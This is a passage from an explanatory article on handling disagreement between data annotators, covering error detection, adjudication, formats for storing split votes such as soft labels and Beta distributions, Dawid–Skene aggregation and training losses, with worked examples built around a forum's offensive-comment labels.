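VariErr took each annotator about 41 hours, or about 20 minutes per item across all annotators. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models for both rounds instead. Four open models, two small and two with about 70 billion parameters, wrote every distinct reason they could find for each label on the same 500 items. Each model then scored its own reasons from 0 to 1. A label counted as an error if all its reasons scored below a threshold.

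The models justified all three labels on nearly every item, whereas people had chosen 1.76 labels on average. One small model wrote 8,845 reasons, compared with 1,933 from people. The models also gave reasons higher scores when they scored them one at a time. After scoring, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt still accepted more than two labels per item.

The best combination found 31 human-identified errors in its top 100, and the others found between 12 and 26. A random order would find 15. This weak result is understandable, because a model's argument for a label doesn't show that any person reads the item that way, and a poor argument is little evidence that the annotator made a mistake.

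Zuo and colleagues relied more on a training experiment. They deleted the labels that the models rejected, trained small classifiers on the rest, and compared the predictions with the votes of 100 crowdworkers. For one classifier, BERT, this raised the F1 score, a measure of classification performance, from 0.584 to as much as 0.642, while deleting the errors that people had found lowered it to 0.550. Neither kind of deletion brought the predictions closer to the crowd's vote shares, and the match often got worse.

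This experiment is a poor test of error detection. The crowd's votes also contain mistakes, so removing real errors can make the match worse. Zuo and colleagues also gave every remaining label an equal share, so deleting one of two labels changed an item from 50:50 to 100:0. *EVADE* may produce useful training data, but people still need to check its list of suspected errors.

### Asking the same person again

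A simpler check is to have annotators label the same item again later. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 200 disputed items from four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. Workers repeated their own answer 74.2% of the time, while two different workers agreed 66.7% of the time. Much apparent disagreement between people therefore also appears when one person labels the same item twice. Few research teams would notice this, since a search of more than 80,000 language-processing papers found only 56 that reported such a check.

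Abercrombie and colleagues suggest looking at how often annotators agree with each other together with how often they repeat their own answers. If annotators disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, they probably have different standards. If they also contradict themselves, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators were careless. When Abercrombie and colleagues tested this scheme, the results did not support it. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but they often disagreed about the sorting, and there was no significant link between the categories and the two measures.

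Having annotators label the same comments twice is not enough to identify slips. With two possible labels, annotators who always know their own view but slip 15% of the time will repeat their answers in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases. Annotators who never slip, but find both labels reasonable for half the comments and choose between them at random, will repeat their answers in 75% of cases. A form that lets annotators select both labels would distinguish the two groups.

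Even experts change their labels. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one expert repeatedly divided the same text into parts and labelled them. The boundaries stayed fairly stable but the labels changed, which looks more like reinterpretation than inattention.

Asking the same annotator again is more useful for protecting a minority label. An annotator who slips 5% of the time would misclick twice on the same comment only once in 400 times, so someone who answers "not offensive" again after two weeks almost certainly means it.

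### Looking at who disagrees

Annotator identifiers also show whether the same people keep dissenting. Suppose four of ten annotators label one sarcastic comment "not offensive", and four do the same for the next. If the dissenters were random, the chance that both groups were the same four people would be 1 in 210. If the same people keep dissenting together, they have something in common.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) uses this idea to group annotators. It calculates how often each pair agrees, sorts the annotators into clusters, and trains on the labels of each cluster. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) starts from known groups instead, and estimates one label per group along with each annotator's reliability. Its simulation had 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels per item. As the groups disagreed more often, majority voting and other standard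 methods got worse at recovering the minority's labels, but *NUTMEG* recovered most of them. Its reliability estimates correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for a similar method that assumes one right answer.

The simulation favours *NUTMEG* because everyone in a simulated group has the same opinion. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) rejects the assumption that people with the same demographic label mostly judge alike. *Who and What?* (2026) likewise found that variation came largely from how individuals responded to particular items and less from their characteristics alone.

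Annotators may also cluster together because they share a bad habit. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who gave a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items and rarely added a second label. Two such annotators would often agree without having the same view of the texts, so a project should compare how many labels people give before interpreting a cluster as a point of view.

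### When the item does not contain the answer

Sometimes the annotators are careful and the item is at fault. "Well done, genius" may be impossible to judge without the rest of the conversation, and annotators can report this only if the form has a "can't solve" option. The ambiguity measure that Klugmann and Kondermann propose includes that option:

ambiguity = 1 − Σ qₖ² / (1 − q₀)

Here q₀ is the share of annotators who choose "can't solve", qₖ is the share who choose label k, and the sum runs over the ordinary labels. The result is the probability that one annotator either finds the item unsolvable or gives a different answer from a second annotator who can solve it. It is 1 if everyone chooses "can't solve".

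Suppose four annotators choose "offensive", two choose "not offensive" and four choose "can't solve". The ambiguity is 1 − (0.16 + 0.04) / 0.6 = 0.67. The annotators who could not answer contribute 0.40 of this, and differences among the rest contribute 0.27. Showing the whole conversation might remove the 0.40, but redefining "offensive" would not.

Adding annotators makes this measure more precise but does not lower it. With the method's default starting assumption, its standard deviation falls from 0.07 for a vote of six to four to 0.006 for a vote of 600 to 400. With very few votes, that assumption strongly affects the estimate, which still averages 0.31 after five unanimous answers. The measure also treats annotators as interchangeable, so it cannot distinguish a careless vote from a sincere one.

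A medical image may not reveal the correct diagnosis, even when one exists. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five types of image classifier to diagnose skin lesions from magnified photographs. All five misclassified the same 823 images, but would have shared about three errors at most if their errors had been independent. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then examined 190 of the misclassified images and 80 that every model had classified correctly.

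| | All models wrong | All models right |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that matched the label | 29.6% | 66.2% |
| Cohen's kappa between doctors and labels | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Fleiss' kappa among the doctors | 0.275 | 0.456 |

Wrong labels probably do not explain these results. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 of the difficult images, and laboratory tests on tissue had confirmed 245 of those labels. Careless or unskilled doctors are also an unlikely explanation, because the same doctors did much better on the other images. An annotator's limitations should show up on easy items too, so when everyone struggles only with certain images, the images are probably the cause.

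More opinions about such a photograph would not help, and a majority vote would often produce a wrong gold label. The project needs a tissue test, a better photograph or an examination of the patient. Blur explains only some of the failures, since the doctors found only 18 of the 270 images too poor to diagnose. The contrast is also sharper than in a normal sample, because the study left out images that only some models got wrong.

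### The case for and against adjudication

In adjudication, annotators discuss their disagreements until they settle on a label, or a senior reviewer decides. This works well when one person has missed a fact. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist went back to the patient's record for each dispute and classified the cause. One category covered cases where both annotators were right but gave different amounts of detail.

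Adjudication can also expose a bad instruction. For *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of AI agents on software tasks, reviewers examined 110 entries that two annotators had labeled differently and changed 17 of the main annotator's labels. Many of the disagreements were about whether to write "not observed" or "unknown", and a clearer definition might have prevented them. A forum that enforces a policy must eventually remove a comment or leave it up, whatever its annotators think.

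People may give way in a discussion without being wrong. Two political scientists who labelled an essay for *Argumentation in Waltz's "Emerging Structure of International Politics"* (2024) resolved all their disagreements by discussion. Most disputes about how the essay's arguments fitted together ended in favour of the person with more experience of the labelling scheme. That person may have been right, or the other may have deferred, but the final labels would look the same either way. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) notes that successful deliberation can depend on training people to argue well and on a collaborative, inclusive tone.

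VariErr shows how many labels a majority can remove, even without a discussion. A rule based on the other annotators' approval would have deleted 236 labels instead of 129. The other annotators rejected 118 reasons for "neutral", but the annotators who wrote them still stood by 92. The danger is greater when a comment attacks a small group. If the group makes up 10% of users, a random panel of five will include at most one member 92% of the time, and a lone member would have to persuade four others.

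Higher agreement after adjudication does not prove that the labels are better. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) makes the same point about video labelling, where agreement can rise because people place boundaries less arbitrarily or because meaningful differences have disappeared.

Adjudication suits disputes about facts and written policy, but it is a poor way to settle differences in personal standards that the project set out to record. A project can also adjudicate without deleting every contested item. *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, found 57 inconsistent items among 1,500. It removed the 21 that did not test the intended risk and kept the other 36 with a flag, because they were valid but fitted more than one category.

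### What to correct, keep and send back

The forum can start by returning disputed comments to their annotators, along with everyone's reasons and no names. It should include a sample of unanimous comments, since all the annotators may have made the same mistake. The outcome then depends on what the annotators say:

- Correct a label if its author withdraws it, if the reason rests on a clear misreading, or if outside evidence such as a tissue test contradicts it.
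- Keep a minority label if its author stands by it and at least one other person finds the reason sound. If the forum is enforcing a policy, the written rule must also allow that reading.
- Rewrite the instruction if the reasons show that people understood the task differently, and have them label the affected comments again.
- Add context if many people choose "can't solve". If there is no more context, record the comment as unsolvable.

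A label can still be valid after the annotator who chose it withdraws their vote. In the newspaper example, one annotator withdrew their vote for "contradiction" but two others accepted the label, so a project could delete the vote and keep the label in the candidate set, the list of answers that are still possible. The hardest case is when an annotator stands by a label that nobody else accepts. Before deleting it, the forum should ask someone with a background similar to the annotator's, because the panel may have had no one else who could understand the reason for it.

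## Choosing how to store labels that disagree

The forum has corrected the obvious slips, but one comment still has six votes for "offensive" and four for "not offensive". The owners must decide what to store in the dataset. If they keep the individual votes, they can calculate a percentage or a majority label later, but they can't recover the votes from either.

### One label, or a list

Under majority vote, the entry for the comment is "offensive", as it would be if all ten annotators had agreed. *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors* (2022) shows how often annotators disagreed in IEMOCAP, a collection of emotional speech in which three annotators labelled each utterance. On 51% of the utterances, only two of the three agreed, and majority vote would record these the same way as unanimous ones. Another 25% had no majority, so a project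 that relies on majority vote would drop them.

The majority label can also poorly represent the individual annotators. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compares individual annotators with the majority label on eight tasks. In detecting disgust in text, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. On a sentiment task, more than 450 of 1,481 annotators had similarly low agreement. Some of these low scores are probably noise, because each text had only about four labels. Experts also differ from their majority, though less. In a radiology study described in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023), 13 specialists diagnosed 427 images, and none of them matched the majority on more than 89%.

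A candidate set keeps both answers, as in {offensive, not offensive}. It has no weights, so a nine-to-one vote and an even split could produce the same entry. A set can mean either that only one of its labels is true or that more than one is, and the dataset's documentation should state which. In partial label learning, a branch of machine learning that trains on such sets, exactly one label in the set is true (Fan, Zhong and colleagues, 2025, *Diffusion Disambiguation Models for Partial Label Learning*). There, {cat, deer} for a blurred photograph means that the animal is one or the other. But {street, inside city} for a LabelMe photograph could mean that both labels fit.

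Sets of labels are more useful when there are many classes. For example, {street, inside city} excludes six of LabelMe's eight categories, but in a two-class task, a set containing both classes excludes nothing.

Someone also has to decide how many votes a label needs to enter the set. Suppose a comment is clearly offensive and each of ten annotators has a 5% chance of marking it "not offensive" by mistake. If one vote is enough, "not offensive" enters the set 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Requiring two votes lowers this to 9% but excludes any sincere view that only one annotator holds. A valid label may also get no votes. Uma and colleagues show a LabelMe photograph with the gold label "street" that every annotator labelled "inside city", so a set built from those votes would not contain the gold label.

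### Shares of the vote

The soft label for the comment is (0.6, 0.4). This records the proportion of votes but not the number of annotators, so 600 votes to 400 would give the same soft label.

Like a forced choice, a soft label doesn't distinguish disagreement between annotators from each annotator's own doubt, even when annotators report that doubt. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), each annotator gives a probability for each label, and the soft label combines these probabilities. Ten annotators who are each 60% sure of a label then produce the same entry as six who are certain of it and four who are certain of the opposite.

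Another limitation of soft labels is that the shares must add up to one, so raising the share of one class means lowering the share of another. *Fuzzy Label* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a landscape photograph that "scenery" and "sky" both describe well. In its illustration, the soft label gives "scenery" 0.35 and "sky" 0.16. A fuzzy label gives every class its own number between 0 and 1, here 0.90 for "scenery" and 0.40 for "sky".

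Response sets cause the same difficulty. In the earlier chatbot reply example, 50% of raters accepted "toxic" and 80% accepted "not toxic". These add up to 130%, so a soft label cannot represent them. A project that lets annotators tick several answers should store the sets, or at least a separate acceptance rate for each label.

### Every vote

The fullest record has one row per vote, with the comment, the annotator's identifier, the label and the other details saved during collection. The owners can then check whether the same four people dissent each time and recalculate the result for a different population. In the earlier example of a comment that attacks a minority, 60% of a panel drawn half from that minority voted "offensive", although the share among all users was only 36%. To correct the panel's figure, the owners need individual votes linked to annotators' backgrounds, which a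 soft label doesn't contain.

### Uncertainty about the shares

Ten votes are a small sample, and a second-order distribution records how far to trust them. It gives a probability to each possible value of p, the share of the whole annotator pool that would say "offensive". Suppose that before the vote every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This is a uniform prior, also written Beta(1, 1). Each vote for "offensive" adds one to the first number and each vote for "not offensive" adds one to the second, which gives Beta(7, 5):

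probability density of p ∝ p⁶ × (1 − p)⁴

mean = 7 / 12 = 0.583

standard deviation = √(7 × 5 / (12² × 13)) = 0.137

The mean is a little below 0.6 because the uniform prior acts like one extra vote on each side. Under this distribution, there is a 73% chance that most of the pool would say "offensive" and a 27% chance that the majority label differs from what most of the pool would say.

For three or more labels, the equivalent is a Dirichlet distribution. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* describes second-order labels as the least studied type, and notes that people are not naturally equipped to give them. Projects therefore have to calculate them from votes. For the forum, it is simpler to store the two counts, 6 and 4. Anyone can rebuild the distribution from them, using a different prior if the uniform one seems wrong.

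The calculation accounts only for chance in who was on the panel and treats all ten votes as equally careful. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) argues for encoding both the probabilities and the uncertainty about them, which it attributes partly to annotators' reliability and confidence.

An even more cautious option is to store a credal set, which is a set of distributions that are all plausible, with no claim about which is most likely. Any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) gives the example "at least 70% probability of cat". In its framework, a hard or soft label is a credal set with one member.

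Wang and Chau expand a soft label into a set of distributions by treating the top label's share as a minimum and allowing any split of the rest. For the forum comment, the set contains every split from 60:40 to 100:0. This rule is convenient for training but strange for a panel of ten, because the Beta calculation gives a 53% chance that the pool's true share is below 60% and therefore outside the set. Wang and Chau acknowledge that their theory assumes the set contains the true distribution. The range of 31% to 83% calculated earlier for this comment is also a credal set, and it better reflects the uncertainty from so few votes.

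### The best way to reach one label

Some projects do need a single answer, and counting votes is a crude way to get it when some annotators are much better than others. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which dealt with errors in patient records, describes a stronger method that is now a standard one. Knowing the true labels helps in estimating each annotator's accuracy, and vice versa. The procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", therefore starts with a rough guess and improves the two estimates in turn.

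*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two steps. For each item, the probability of a true label k is

P(true label is k) ∝ πₖ × θ₁(j₁ | k) × θ₂(j₂ | k) × …

Here πₖ is the share of all items whose true label is k. The term θ₁(j₁ | k) is the probability that annotator 1 would give their recorded answer, j₁, when the true label is k. Each annotator has one such term.

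Suppose that two annotators who are right 90% of the time call a comment offensive, and three who are right 60% of the time say that it isn't. If offensive and inoffensive comments are equally common, the odds that the comment is offensive are

(0.9 / 0.1)² × (0.4 / 0.6)³ = 81 × 8/27 = 24 to 1

The method gives a 96% probability of "offensive", although a majority vote would have chosen "not offensive". The result also depends on how common offensive comments are. If only one comment in 20 is offensive, the odds are 24 to 19, and the probability falls to 56%.

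Next, the method updates the error rates, counting each comment in proportion to these probabilities. Suppose one of the weaker annotators has labelled three comments, and their current probabilities of being offensive are 0.96, 0.80 and 0.10. The annotator marked only the middle one as offensive. The estimated share of offensive comments that this annotator catches is

0.80 / (0.96 + 0.80 + 0.10) = 43%

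A similar calculation for inoffensive comments gives 82%. The annotator therefore seems to miss insults more often than they raise false alarms, so their next "not offensive" label will count for less than the same label from someone who raises false alarms as rarely but misses fewer insults. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Keeping separate error rates for each label is an advantage. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation with twelve annotators and three labels per item. With five expert and seven mediocre annotators, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7% of the true labels and majority vote recovered 85.4%. The gap was wider in another version, where annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. There, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% and majority vote 79.4%. Each simulated item had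 one true label, as Dawid–Skene assumes.

GLAD, a later method, also allows for difficult items:

P(annotator is right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × β))

α is the annotator's ability, and β is higher for easier items. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time when β is 1.5, but only 60% of the time when β is 0.2. A split vote can then be a sign of a hard item instead of bad annotators. But GLAD still assumes that a single right answer exists.

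### What happens to a coherent minority

Suppose the forum's ten annotators label 100 comments without making any mistakes. They all agree on 80, half of which are offensive. The other 20 are insults between friends, which the same six annotators always mark as offensive and the other four never do.

Dawid–Skene can start from the vote shares, so each of the 20 disputed comments begins with a 60% probability of being offensive. The expected number of offensive comments is 40 + 20 × 0.6 = 52. The four dissenters marked only 40 comments as offensive, so they seem to catch 77% of them. The other six seem to catch all of them, with false alarms on 17% of the inoffensive ones. With these error rates, the odds for each disputed comment become

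(0.52 × 1⁶ × 0.231⁴) / (0.48 × 0.167⁶ × 1⁴) ≈ 143 to 1

One round raises the 60% to 99.3%. Further rounds push it towards 100%, and the method estimates that the four dissenters miss a third of all offensive comments. It cannot represent a second standard, so it treats the people who hold one as unreliable labellers.

Kohli found the same effect in two sets of chatbot conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe. Dawid–Skene gave one label a probability above 99% for 92% of the conversations in one set and 98% in the other. It estimated that raters recognise a safe conversation only 50% to 61% of the time, little better than chance. When Kohli used ten ratings per conversation from the more fully rated set, the entropy of the raw vote shares had a correlation of 0.63 with the entropy of the full panel's votes, compared with 0.23 for the entropy of Dawid–Skene's probabilities.

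Kohli points out that this comparison takes the full panel's vote shares as the standard. Someone who believes that each conversation is either safe or unsafe would expect a good method to depart from those shares, so the disagreement is about the task, not the algorithm. A project can also relax the assumption that each item has a single true label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* gives each annotator their own true label for an item, and NUTMEG, described in the previous section, estimates one per group.

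### Two meanings of 60%

The number 0.6 can mean the share of people who would call the comment offensive, or the probability that the comment is in fact offensive. The second meaning makes sense only if there is a correct answer. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) uses the first meaning and treats variation between annotators as a reflection of real differences in how people see the world, while Dawid–Skene uses the second and assumes that each comment has a true label.

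Even when an item has a correct answer, an answer's vote share is a bad estimate of the probability that it is correct. If each member of a very large crowd is right 70% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, about 70% of them will vote for the right answer on every item. The majority is then almost always right, but its vote share suggests a 30% chance of error. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*. Vote shares are calibrated when, for example, answers with a 70% share are right 70% of the time. As a crowd grows, its vote shares become calibrated only if its average accuracy approaches 100%.

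On 39 datasets with human labels and known answers, vote shares were too cautious, with an average gap of 12 percentage points between the share and the actual accuracy. Dawid–Skene was too confident, perhaps because real annotators share mistakes that the method counts as independent evidence.

Neither vote shares nor Dawid–Skene is always better calibrated. On 800 pairs of sentences with ten human labels each, the calibration gap was 16.9 points for vote shares and 6.8 for Dawid–Skene. When language models labelled the same pairs, the gaps were 1.5 and 8.9 points, respectively. Singer and colleagues suggest averaging the two methods and then adjusting the result with temperature scaling, which cut the average gap for majority vote to 8.5 points. This requires some items with known answers, so it can't be used for a comment whose label is purely a matter of opinion.

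Confusing the two meanings can lead to a bad decision. Suppose that ten doctors examine a scan and six say that the patient has a disease. Each doctor is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and the patient had a 50% chance of having the disease before the doctors examined the scan. The four dissenting votes cancel four of the six, which leaves odds of (0.7 / 0.3)² = 5.4 to 1, or a probability of 84%. If treating a healthy patient does three times as much harm as failing to treat a sick one, treatment is the better choice when the probability of disease is above 75%. The patient should therefore be treated, but someone who mistook the 60% vote share for the probability of disease would decide against it.

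| Probability of disease | Expected harm of treating | Expected harm of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (the vote share, wrongly used) | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 84% (the actual probability) | 0.47 | 0.84 |

A clinic that mistakes the vote share for the probability will wait when it should treat.

The forum can make the opposite mistake. Suppose it hides any comment that at least 30% of users would find offensive, and four out of ten annotators object to a new one. The estimated share is 40%, so the forum should hide the comment. If a developer runs the votes through the doctors' formula, the result is 16% and the comment stays up. The formula is wrong here because it calculates the probability of a hidden fact, while the forum's rule depends on how many users would object. Developers can easily prevent both mistakes by naming the column "share_of_votes" or "probability_correct" instead of "score",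 which could mean either.

### The case for releasing every label

Perspectivism is the view that differences between annotators are information worth keeping. Cabitza and colleagues distinguish weak perspectivists, who collect many opinions but may still reduce them to one label, from strong perspectivists, who keep them all through training and testing. A related manifesto calls on researchers to publish datasets without merging the labels.

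Cabitza and colleagues argue that some things do not fit a single category, and that disagreement can help people decide borderline cases. They also object to presenting a majority's opinion as objective fact. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, add that developers often confuse statistical bias with prejudice. An annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased. But if that annotator belongs to the group that a comment attacks and understands the comment better than the others do, the average may be the prejudiced answer.

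Keeping more than a merged label also has a practical benefit, because later users may have questions the dataset's makers did not think of. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe four levels of release: one merged label, the share of votes, each annotator's labels without names, and those labels with background information. The fullest level let them check whether the majority label in the sentiment data represented some groups better than others, which merged labels would not have allowed. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority, compared with 0.37 for Black annotators. This gap is small, and there was no significant difference by gender or politics.

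### The case against

The most common objection is cost, though this applies more to collecting labels than to storing them. Ten votes on each of 10,000 comments fit in a tiny file of 100,000 short rows, but collecting them takes ten times as much work as collecting one vote per comment. Cabitza and colleagues suggest at least 12 raters for a yes-or-no task, so that a statistically significant majority can emerge. With 12 raters, the vote must be at least ten to two to be significant at the usual 5% level. Few hospitals could spare 12 specialists for every image. But a project that already has several labels per item saves almost nothing by deleting them. Software adds to the cost, since most standard training methods are designed for one label per item.

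Privacy is a more serious problem. The sentiment data that Prabhakaran and colleagues studied included only one non-binary annotator and two who identified as Middle Eastern. Anyone who knew that such a person had taken part might be able to pick out all their answers, even if names were removed. This could harm the annotator if the dataset were about hate speech or politics. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore recommend releasing background information only when it is "viable to do so responsibly". Fleisig and colleagues also warn that repeatedly asking minority groups to label abuse burdens them, especially if the resulting system does not serve them any better.

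Keeping every vote does not guarantee a fair picture of opinion when some groups are this small. Prabhakaran and colleagues left out any group with fewer than 50 annotators because there was too little data to analyse. Another of their datasets, on hate speech, has 86,529 labels from only 18 people, or about 4,800 each. The individual votes record those 18 people's views in great detail but reveal little about anyone else's. Crowdworkers are also not a cross-section of the public, since those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in the United States are disproportionately young and white.

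Unmerged files also preserve annotators' mistakes. If a project stops treating disagreement as a sign of poor work, it needs another way to detect it. Fleisig and colleagues point to work in which researchers include control items on which no reasonable person would disagree, then check which annotators get them wrong.

Many uses, such as moderation and medical treatment, need one answer, which is a strong argument for having a rule that turns votes into a decision. That need is only a weak reason to discard the votes afterwards. The forum can store the ten votes, the final ruling and the rule that produced it in separate columns. If it later changes the rule from a simple majority to a 30% threshold, it can recalculate every ruling without paying anyone to label the comments again.

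For a project with several votes per item, it is therefore sensible to keep every vote internally by default, and to publish the votes if the annotators have consented and nobody is easy to identify. If publishing them is too risky, vote counts are a good substitute, because they protect annotators better and still show how many people voted and how they split. A single label is enough when the task has a clear answer and people rarely disagree.

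| Format | Entry for the 6:4 comment | Data needed | Information kept | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "offensive" | A few votes | Most popular answer | Clear tasks, quick rulings |
| Dawid–Skene label | One answer with a probability, depending on who voted | Identifiers and many items per annotator | Likeliest answer, annotators' error rates | Factual tasks with annotators of uneven skill |
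| Candidate set | {offensive, not offensive} | Votes or response sets, and a rule for inclusion | Which answers remain open | Tasks with many overlapping classes |
| Soft label | (0.6, 0.4) | Ten or more votes, if possible | Share of each answer | Predicting how opinion divides |
| Second-order distribution | Beta(7, 5), or the counts 6 and 4 | Vote counts and a prior | Shares and how precise they are | Small panels, or panels of different sizes |
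| Credal set | Any share from 31% to 83% | Vote counts, or partial statements such as "at least 70%" | Range of plausible shares | Cautious decisions |
| One label per annotator | Ten rows | Identifiers, consent and privacy protection | Who gave which answer | Studying groups, changing the rule later |

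## Training a classifier on labels that disagree

The forum's owners can use the ten votes stored for each comment to train a model to judge new ones. For each comment, the model outputs a probability q for "offensive" and 1 − q for "not offensive". Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to lower the loss, so the probability the model learns to give a disputed comment depends on how the loss is calculated from the votes.

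### What the loss rewards

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

Here p(y) is the share the label gives to answer y, and q(y) is the model's probability for it. A hard label gives one answer a share of 1, so the loss is −log q(y) for that answer and keeps falling until q(y) reaches 1. With the soft label (0.6, 0.4), both answers contribute to the loss.

| Predicted chance of "offensive" | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
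|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.85 |

To see why the soft-label loss is lowest at 0.60, split it into the two quantities used earlier to measure disagreement:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p / q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) depends only on the votes, so the model cannot change it. The KL divergence is never negative. This follows from the fact that log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1:

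−KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log (q / p) ≤ Σ p (q / p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0

The two sides are equal only if q = p for every answer, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the annotators' vote shares. For the forum comment, the minimum loss is 0.673, which is the entropy of the votes. Predicting 0.99 for the majority answer raises the loss by 1.18.

The two kinds of label can move a model's prediction in opposite directions. A classifier computes a score and converts it to a probability, and the slope of the loss with respect to that score is q − p, the predicted probability minus the label. If the model predicts 0.90, the slope with the hard label of 1 is −0.1, so training raises the prediction. With the soft label of 0.6, the slope is +0.3, so training lowers it.

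A model trained on hard labels can still make uncertain predictions, because it gives similar comments similar probabilities. Suppose the forum has thousands of sarcastic comments that the model cannot tell apart, and 60% of people find each one offensive. If one randomly chosen person labels each comment, 60% of the labels are "offensive", and the model's best prediction is 60%. If the labels are majority votes, the best prediction rises to 68% with the panels of five described earlier and to 98% with panels of 101. A forum that pays for larger panels and then takes the majority therefore gets predictions that are further from the real division of opinion.

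### One copy per vote

Repeated labelling teaches the shares using hard labels alone. The comment goes into the training file ten times, six times as "offensive" and four times as "not offensive". The average loss over the copies is

(−6 log q − 4 log (1 − q)) / 10 = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log (1 − q)

Averaging the loss over one copy of the comment per vote gives the soft-label loss again. With six votes for one label and four for the other, the loss at q = 0.6 is (6 × 0.511 + 4 × 0.916) / 10 = 0.673. Any training software can do this, since each row has one label. However, a comment with 20 votes counts twice as much as one with ten unless the developer divides each copy's weight by the comment's number of votes. Each vote also adds a row to the file.

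In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) keep one row per item and change its label between passes through the data. One method cycles through the item's votes, and the other draws a label at random from the vote shares before each pass. They prove that random drawing has the same loss and slope, on average, as a soft label. It only adds noise, with a variance of p(1 − p) for each answer, where p is the answer's vote share. That variance is 0.24 for the forum comment and zero for an item with unanimous votes.

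They tested this on the relabelled CIFAR-10 photographs described earlier. They trained a small image classifier on a few votes per photograph, then scored it on other photographs by its cross-entropy against the full panel's vote shares.

| Votes per photograph | Soft labels | Cycling through votes | Drawing votes at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.560 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.537 | 0.549 |
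| 25 | 0.539 | 0.512 | 0.517 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.524 | 0.529 |

Changing hard labels beat fixed soft labels in every row. The gaps are small and each figure averages only five runs, so no comparison is significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Soft labels also scored worse with 50 votes than with 25, which is another sign of noise. When the models learned from the full panel's shares, the three methods had statistically indistinguishable losses, between 0.49 and 0.51. Majority labels gave a loss of 0.73.

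A likely reason a changing label does better with few votes is that five votes give a poor estimate of the panel's shares. With a soft label, the model is trained to match that estimate exactly on every pass, while a changing label makes the estimate harder to memorise. The gains were somewhat larger where the few votes were furthest from the full panel's shares, but the correlation was only 0.05 to 0.16.

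### One output per annotator

Neither soft labels nor repeated votes tell the model who voted for what. A model with a separate output for each annotator can use that information. Its shared layers turn a comment x into a list of numbers, h = f(x). Annotator j's own output layer then turns h into a probability p⁽ʲ⁾(y | x) for each answer. The loss covers only the votes that exist:

loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ −log p⁽ʲ⁾(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ), where j runs over the annotators who labelled comment i

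Xu and Jurgens trace the idea to a 2013 statistical model that treated annotators as related tasks, followed by neural versions from 2018. Training on a comment adjusts the shared layers and the outputs for the annotators who labelled it. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that this also benefits the outputs for the other annotators, because they use the same layers.

The model predicts each annotator's label for a new comment, and the forum has to combine the predictions. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 55%, 20% and 90% that three annotators would label the comment "offensive". Averaging the probabilities gives 55%, but counting predicted votes gives 67%, because two of the three probabilities are above one half.

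This design suits the friendly insults that the same six annotators always mark and the other four never do. Separate outputs can learn both standards, while a soft-label model can only predict 60% for all such comments. The forum can also reweight the outputs. In the earlier example of a comment that attacks a minority, it could average the outputs for minority annotators and for other annotators separately, then weight the two averages 10:90. If each output predicts its annotator well, this would correct the panel's 60% to the users' 36%.

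Besides annotator identifiers, training a separate output layer for each annotator mainly requires enough labels from each person. If the shared layers represent a comment with 768 numbers, a typical size, an output layer for two answers has 2 × 768 + 2 = 1,538 parameters. Thirty labelled comments from one person are very little data for fitting them. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) lists missing labels and large pools of annotators as similar complications.

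A smaller design learns a short embedding for each annotator and feeds it into one shared model. This increased the model's size by less than 1% in *You Are What You Annotate* (2023). *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation* (2023) places such hybrids between a single model of the majority vote, which leaves out individual differences, and a separate model for each person, which uses none of what annotators have in common.

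### Training on a list of possible answers

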